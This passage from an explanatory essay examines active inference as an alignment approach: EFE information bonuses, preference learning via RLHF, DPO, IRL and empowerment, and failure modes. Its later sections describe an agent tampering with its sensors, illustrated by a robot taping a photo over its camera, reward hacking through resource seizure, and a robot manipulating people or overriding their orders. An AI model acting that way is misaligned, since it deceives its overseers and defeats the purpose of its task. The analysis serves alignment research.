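Now suppose both doors pay 1, so the clue is worthless. The Bayes-optimal and open-loop agents both ignore it. The EFE agent compares 0.9 + 0.693/λ with 1, so it still buys the clue whenever λ is below 6.93. No value of λ gives the right choice in both games, because any λ low enough to make the agent buy the useful clue in the first game also makes it buy the useless one here.

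Raising the stakes makes this worse. If the right door gives a reward of 1,000 and the wrong one −1,000, an agent with λ = 10 still won't give up 0.1 for the clue, because the bonus depends on how much the agent will learn and not on what the knowledge is worth. This matters for the claim that information gain makes an agent cautious, because people want a machine to check more when something could go badly wrong and less when little is at stake, and the standard EFE planner doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

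The example shows why choosing λ is hard. The right weight depends on how useful each piece of information will be, which the open-loop planner was meant to avoid calculating. The example does not contradict Wei's theorem, since it ends after two steps and the clue provides only 0.69 nats.

Wei generalizes the warning about useless clues. In an ordinary POMDP, greater certainty tends to be more valuable because it helps the agent choose. With an information-gain bonus, an uncertain agent can collect more because it has more left to learn, and Wei writes that such an agent may be "distracted" from its task. The bonus is also the same whether the robot learns what is in a box by reading the label or by breaking the box open, so any penalty for the breakage has to come from the preferences.

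"Sophisticated" EFE removes only one of the two mistakes. It plans with the beliefs the agent will hold after each observation, so it includes the benefit of using the clue to choose the right door. It assigns buying the clue a value of 0.9 + 0.693/λ, and the agent always buys when the clue is useful. But it still adds the information bonus, so when both doors give a reward of 1, the agent makes the same mistake as under the standard version.

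| | Bayes-optimal | Open-loop, no bonus | Standard EFE | Sophisticated EFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One door pays 1, the other −1 | Buys | Guesses | Buys if λ < 6.93 | Buys |
| Both doors pay 1 | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy | Buys if λ < 6.93 | Buys if λ < 6.93 |

For this reason Wei no longer treats sophisticated EFE as an approximation to the Bayes-optimal policy. It would be the Bayes-optimal policy if it didn't include the information bonus. A designer who can run this kind of planning and cares only about reward would therefore do best to drop the bonus, but one who wants the agent to learn for its own sake, for example to map an unfamiliar building, has a reason to keep it.

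### Results in three mazes

Nuijten and colleagues compared planners with and without information terms in a T-shaped maze, where the reward was in one of two arms and a cue elsewhere showed which. All three methods with an information term visited the cue in all 200 episodes and always found the reward. Two versions without it never visited the cue and succeeded about half the time. The team concludes that the epistemic priors are necessary for reliable information-seeking, but neither of those two versions could anticipate learning from the cue. An untested alternative, a Bayes-optimal reward maximizer, would also have gone to the cue, because seeing it raises the chance of finding the reward from one half to certainty.

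Their second maze had random transitions and a safe option worth 0.33, while the correct goal was worth 1 and a wrong one −1. Standard EFE planning visited the cue in only 66% of episodes and reached the correct goal in 61%. Sophisticated inference always visited the cue and reached the correct goal 94% of the time, and the team's new method reached it every time. All three methods had information terms, so the difference came from whether the planner could plan on reacting to later observations.

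In the third test, an agent that could see only the squares next to it had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The team's method and one of the two versions without an information term both succeeded in 89% of episodes, but the version without the term took slightly fewer steps on average (27.3 against 30.7). That version has its own correction to stop the planner from relying on lucky outcomes. The other version, which had neither the correction nor the epistemic priors, succeeded in only 4%. The agent came across the key and door as it moved around, so it didn't need a separate reason to look for them. The information term didn't help AXIOM in most of its games either.

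## Getting the preferences from people

The fourth premise is that designers can obtain suitable preference distributions from people. It matters most for alignment because an agent that plans perfectly towards the wrong goal is still misaligned. Most of Wei's writing on learning goals concerns systems trained with rewards, but designers who want a preference distribution have to rely on the same evidence of what people do and what they choose when asked.

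### Demonstrations and comparisons

The simplest method is imitation. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains a language model to reproduce good answers written by people. Wei described the main weakness of this in a 2024 blog post on the purpose of RLHF. During training, the model continues text from the dataset, but in use it continues its own text. One mistake can put it in a situation that its training data didn't cover, which makes the next mistake more likely. If its error rate on familiar inputs is ε, its total error over T steps can grow in proportion to T²ε. If people also label the right action in the situations that the model's own output leads to, the total grows only in proportion to Tε.

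Suppose a driving program has a 1% chance of leaving the road at each step, and gets every step wrong once it has left. Over 100 steps it makes about 37 mistakes on average, compared with one if it recovers immediately each time.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and RLHF both reduce this problem by letting the model act and scoring what it does. IRL still can't outperform its demonstrations, because it aims to reproduce them, but RLHF can, since people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. Wei called this gain perhaps "dubious" in practice. It requires both an accurate learned reward and demonstrations that leave room for improvement, but models tend to exploit errors in learned rewards, and developers work hard to make their demonstrations good. Wei pointed to results for Meta's Llama 2, where the fine-tuned model earned rewards comparable to those of the RLHF versions.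 Much of RLHF's benefit may therefore come from teaching the model to handle its own output.

Since then, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. This has shown that models can go well beyond human examples when the reward is reliable. But it doesn't resolve Wei's doubt about rewards learned from people's judgements, because no program can check whether a plan respects what somebody wants.

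Direct preference optimization (DPO) appears to avoid rewards altogether. It trains a language model directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. However, rearranging the formula for the target distribution of KL-penalized RLHF gives

r(x) = β log [π(x)/π₀(x)] + β log Z

The last term cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, so DPO uses the model's own probabilities as an implicit reward. In a second post, Wei showed that RLHF and DPO update this reward in the same way. They also share a flaw in that they learn only from answers people have compared, so nothing corrects the reward for other answers. IRL corrects it by lowering the reward for things the model does and the expert doesn't. Wei concluded that continuing to collect relevant feedback and retraining quickly matter more than whether the reward is explicit. Developers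 had already started running DPO in repeated rounds.

Wei has also studied a way to learn a preference distribution directly from comparisons. It assumes that a person picks answer A over answer B with probability P̃(A)/[P̃(A) + P̃(B)]. If people choose A 80% of the time, the fitted distribution makes A four times as probable as B. But the 80% measures how consistently people choose A, not how often they want B, so an agent that matches the distribution may produce B more often than they would like. And if everyone slightly prefers A, the distribution gives A nearly all the probability, even though nobody would much mind B.

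### Separating wants from beliefs

People's choices also depend on what they believe. Suppose two people each buy a $2 lottery ticket with a $1 million prize. One thinks the chance of winning is 1 in 400,000, which makes the ticket worth $2.50. The other knows the chance is 1 in a million, which makes it worth $1, but gets another $1.50 of enjoyment from playing. Both make the same choice, but an assistant should explain the odds to the first and might buy tickets for the second.

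In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2023), Wei, Zeng and colleagues infer a demonstrator's reward function and model of the world together. "Bayesian theory of mind" means explaining behaviour by what someone wants and believes. In the full version of the paper, Wei and colleagues prove that behaviour alone can't determine both the reward function and the model, because for any other model the demonstrator might have, some reward function explains the same behaviour equally well.

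They therefore add an assumption about how accurate the demonstrator's model is. Their method looks for the reward and beliefs that maximize the average of

log π̂(a|s) + w log P̂(s′|s,a)

The first part measures how well the inferred reward and beliefs predict the demonstrator's actions. The second measures how well those beliefs predict what happened next. A large weight w amounts to assuming that the demonstrator understands the world well.

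A large w also makes the learned policy robust. It forces the world model to be accurate in situations the data cover, but does not constrain it elsewhere. Training then makes the model pessimistic about unfamiliar situations, because it lowers the value of whatever the learner does there. The learner has to perform well even under these worst-case assumptions. Other methods need a separate penalty to achieve this.

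In a small test, an expert travelled across a 5×5 grid to one corner. Wei and colleagues wrote the reward as the logarithm of a preference distribution over states, which here were the possible target squares. The correct distribution gave the corner a probability of 1. With w = 0.001, the method gave the corner only 0.21, and the agent's simulated paths included illegal diagonal moves towards it. With w = 0.5, the corner got 0.43, and most of the rest went to the two squares next to it. Raising w to 10 made little difference.

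That is good enough for a reward maximizer, which only needs the corner to score highest. But an agent that treats the distribution as a target would try to spend more than half its time on other squares.

The team also tested two versions of the method in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, using three simulated robots and three datasets for each. The methods learned from ten expert demonstrations per robot, plus other recorded movements. The team's versions did best in six of the nine combinations and came very close to the best in two. In the ninth, a rival method did significantly better, probably because the data included little expert-like movement and the pessimism in the team's method made the robot too cautious.

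Assuming an accurate world model makes sense for an expert robot controller, but less so for ordinary people. With a large w, the method would model both lottery players as knowing the odds and infer that both enjoy playing. Wei and colleagues leave biased and imperfect demonstrators to future work.

### Helping people without learning their goals

In April 2025, Wei examined a proposal for assistants that don't infer rewards. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train an assistant to increase a person's empowerment, the influence of their actions on future states. They measure it by the mutual information between the person's current action a and a later state s⁺:

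I(a; s⁺) = H[P(s⁺)] − E[H[P(s⁺|a)]]

Empowerment is high when the person can bring about many different outcomes and each action has a predictable effect. Suppose someone in a wheelchair is in a hall with two closed doors. Whether they steer left or right, they stay in the hall, so their empowerment is zero. If the assistant opens both doors and the person uses them equally often, their empowerment rises to log 2, or about 0.69. The assistant has helped without knowing which room the person wants. Myers and colleagues report that their method beat earlier ones on synthetic benchmarks and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

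However, the measure depends on how varied the person's choices are. If they go left nine times out of ten, their empowerment is only 0.33, and if they always go left it is zero, because an observer learns nothing from their action. An assistant that maximizes empowerment therefore has some reason to keep people from settling into a habit.

Myers and colleagues link empowerment to what people want with a theorem:

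√(empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward

Here β measures how reliably the person chooses better actions. If the theorem holds, increasing empowerment raises the minimum average reward. The theorem assumes that the time horizon is long enough, that every state is reachable, and that people's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. The average therefore gives goals that few people have the same weight as common ones.

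Wei found gaps in two steps of the proof. One is the claim that a person's actions carry no more information about future states than about the person's reward. Wei wasn't sure that the standard theorem cited for this applies, because the proof seems to treat the reward as depending on the actions, rather than the actions on the reward. Someone who flips a light switch at random, for example, controls the light but reveals nothing about what they want. Wei thought the inequality might still hold, depending on the environment.

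The other step shows that the information is at most (β/e)², then multiplies this limit by the square of an expected reward between 0 and 1. This isn't valid because it can lower the limit, and a quantity below 1 isn't necessarily below 0.5. Wei concluded that the result does hold when the person wants to reach a single goal, worth a reward of 1, and can reach it with the assistant's help.

Even then, Wei argued, the assistant infers what the person wants. Calculating empowerment directly would require a model of how the person acts. Myers and colleagues' assistant has no explicit model, but learning from interaction with the person builds one into its policy. Suppose a person surrounded by blocks keeps moving towards the upper right, and the assistant learns to clear the blocks on that side. It has inferred where the person wants to go, even if its program contains no reward function.

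Doing without an explicit reward therefore mostly changes where information about what people want is stored. DPO stores it in the language model's probabilities, and an empowerment-maximizing assistant in its learned behaviour. A preference distribution stores it in explicit numbers, but a designer still has to obtain those numbers.

### When the preferences are wrong

If the designer gets those numbers wrong, an active inference agent will pursue the wrong preferences as faithfully as a reinforcement learning agent pursues a wrong reward. This objection is an inference from Wei's conversion formula, not a published criticism. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, come close to it when they write that aligned behaviour depends on choosing the right generative model, which they call an open problem. (A generative model is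 the agent's model of how its observations arise, and in active inference it also contains the preferences.)

Their best reply is that expected free energy (EFE) makes agents cautious. The risk term penalizes plans that might lead to outcomes with a low preferred probability, and an uncertain agent has a reason to ask questions before it acts. But the penalty depends on the preferred probabilities the designer sets. If a plan has a 10% chance of breaking a vase and the preferred probability of a broken vase is 0.001, that outcome adds 0.1 × log(0.1/0.001), or about 0.46, to the risk. If the designer mistakenly set the preferred probability to 0.1, the outcome would add nothing.

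Asking questions helps more, provided that the agent treats people's preferences as something it still has to learn. Da Costa and colleagues propose that the agent should infer people's world models, including their preferences, and act to fulfil those preferences. Cooperative IRL is a similar approach from reinforcement learning, in which an assistant is unsure of a person's reward and updates its beliefs by watching them. Wei notes that a chatbot of this kind would ask whether a user wants a short or a detailed answer. The benefit comes from the agent's uncertainty about the goal, which a designer can build in with either kind of objective.

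### Tampering with the sensors

An agent with preferences over observations can satisfy them by changing what it observes instead of changing the world. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan asks Kulveit, an alignment researcher, why someone who acts to fulfil a prediction that they will see their hand holding a cup wouldn't just look at a picture of it.

Kulveit replied that a static picture wouldn't fool the person because it wouldn't fit their model of the world, but a convincing enough illusion might. In the rubber hand experiments, people see a fake hand being stroked while they feel matching strokes on their own hidden hand, and they begin to treat the fake hand as theirs. Kulveit suggested that people might be fooled this way more often if good illusions were easier to make.

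A designer can also reply by placing the preferences on states instead of observations. Suppose a robot faces a dirty floor and has a preference of 0.99 for clean and 0.01 for dirty. Cleaning works 90% of the time, and the camera then shows the result reliably. Alternatively, the robot can tape a photograph of a clean floor over the camera. Its EFE for each plan is as follows (lower is better):

| Preferences over | Clean the floor | Cover the camera |
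|---|---|---|
| Observations | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| States | 0.14 | 4.61 |

If the robot has preferences over observations, it covers the camera with the photograph, even though it gets credit for the information it would gain by looking at the floor. It cleans the floor if its preferences are over states, as long as it understands that the photograph leaves the floor dirty. A reward for the state of the floor gives the same protection, and the reward in Wei's definition of a POMDP already depends on states. The usual two-term formula for EFE is more vulnerable to this problem than Wei's POMDP reward because it places preferences on observations.

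In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) describes a similar danger, that a powerful system trained to predict its inputs could learn to seize resources to make those inputs easy to predict. Kiefer jokes in a footnote that this is called "active inference". Kiefer, whose affiliations include VERSES, thinks the deeper cause of reward hacking is that an agent simulated on a digital computer has no motivation apart from the objective in its program, so it has no reason not to exploit that objective. In Kiefer's view, living things draw their motivation from the physical fluctuations of their own bodies, which lets them revise even deep drives.

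Kiefer also applies this criticism to digital agents that minimize free energy, so the paper does not support VERSES's claim that its software agents are intrinsically safe. Kiefer allows that objectives that keep a quantity near a target may be more stable than ones that maximize it without limit, and that objectives spread across many local calculations may be slightly harder to hack. The paper reports no experiments. Kiefer considers even plankton "deeply aligned" with humans, so this kind of alignment doesn't guarantee agreement about any particular goal.

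### Confusing wants with expectations

Filan also questions whether prediction and desire can be the same kind of thing, since a belief should change when it doesn't match the world, while a person with an unmet desire tries to change the world. Kulveit explains that active inference handles this with "fixed priors", a term he considers unfortunate. For example, a person's expectation of a normal body temperature doesn't adjust when they get cold, so they put on a jacket. He thinks perception and action differ mainly at the body's boundary, where muscles can act on a prediction but light-sensitive cells can't.

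Kulveit also thinks the theory predicts some wishful thinking. For example, someone hoping to meet a friend may mistake a stranger's face for the friend's. People do make such mistakes, so this may be a strength in a theory of people, but it is a worrying tendency to build into a machine.

The confusion can also affect how a machine interprets people. Da Costa and colleagues define a person's well-being as log P(d), the log probability of their experience d under their own model. Suppose someone with a chronic illness expects to be in pain on 90% of days. If P(d) is that forecast, a painful day scores −0.11 and a pain-free day scores −2.30, so an assistant that maximizes the score would favour painful days. Da Costa and colleagues intend the model to describe how things should be from the person's perspective, which would give a different result. But the assistant would then have to separate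 the person's hopes from their forecasts, which Wei and colleagues showed can't be done from behaviour alone.

Da Costa and colleagues sketch how a robot could follow Isaac Asimov's fictional law against harming humans by preferring low harm under this definition. They acknowledge that a robot that understands people well could use that understanding to manipulate them, or override their orders for what it takes to be their own good. They therefore want to limit its power to intervene until it understands what is good for people better than people do. They report no alignment experiments, and write that researchers have yet to develop agents that can represent others whose world models differ from their own.

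The best reply to the worry about confusing forecasts with preferences is to keep them separate. The EFE formula already does this, using Q for the agent's forecasts and P̃ for its preferences. *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) goes further by proposing agents built on language models that write their beliefs and preferences as separate English sentences. A belief might describe what usually happens when the agent rotates a pattern, and a preference might be to favour simple solutions. People could then read and correct both.

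Wen considers the usual numerical preferences no more transparent than neural network weights in complex environments, which contradicts one of the main arguments for active inference. Preferences written as sentences might sound safe but have little to do with how the model that wrote them acts, a risk Wen warns of in a related method. The paper reports no experiments, but it proposes using puzzles from a reasoning benchmark to measure whether agents respond to correction during a task and whether their preferences drift from the original instructions.

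Kulveit's support for active inference is cautious. He told Filan that alignment would have better prospects with something like a physics of intelligent systems than with a collection of heuristics, and he sees active inference as an attempt at such a physics. But he compared it to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, when physicists were still unsure which formulations were equivalent. He accepted that its equations can be read as reinforcement learning with added terms for information, and said his slight preference for the active inference view may be a matter of taste.
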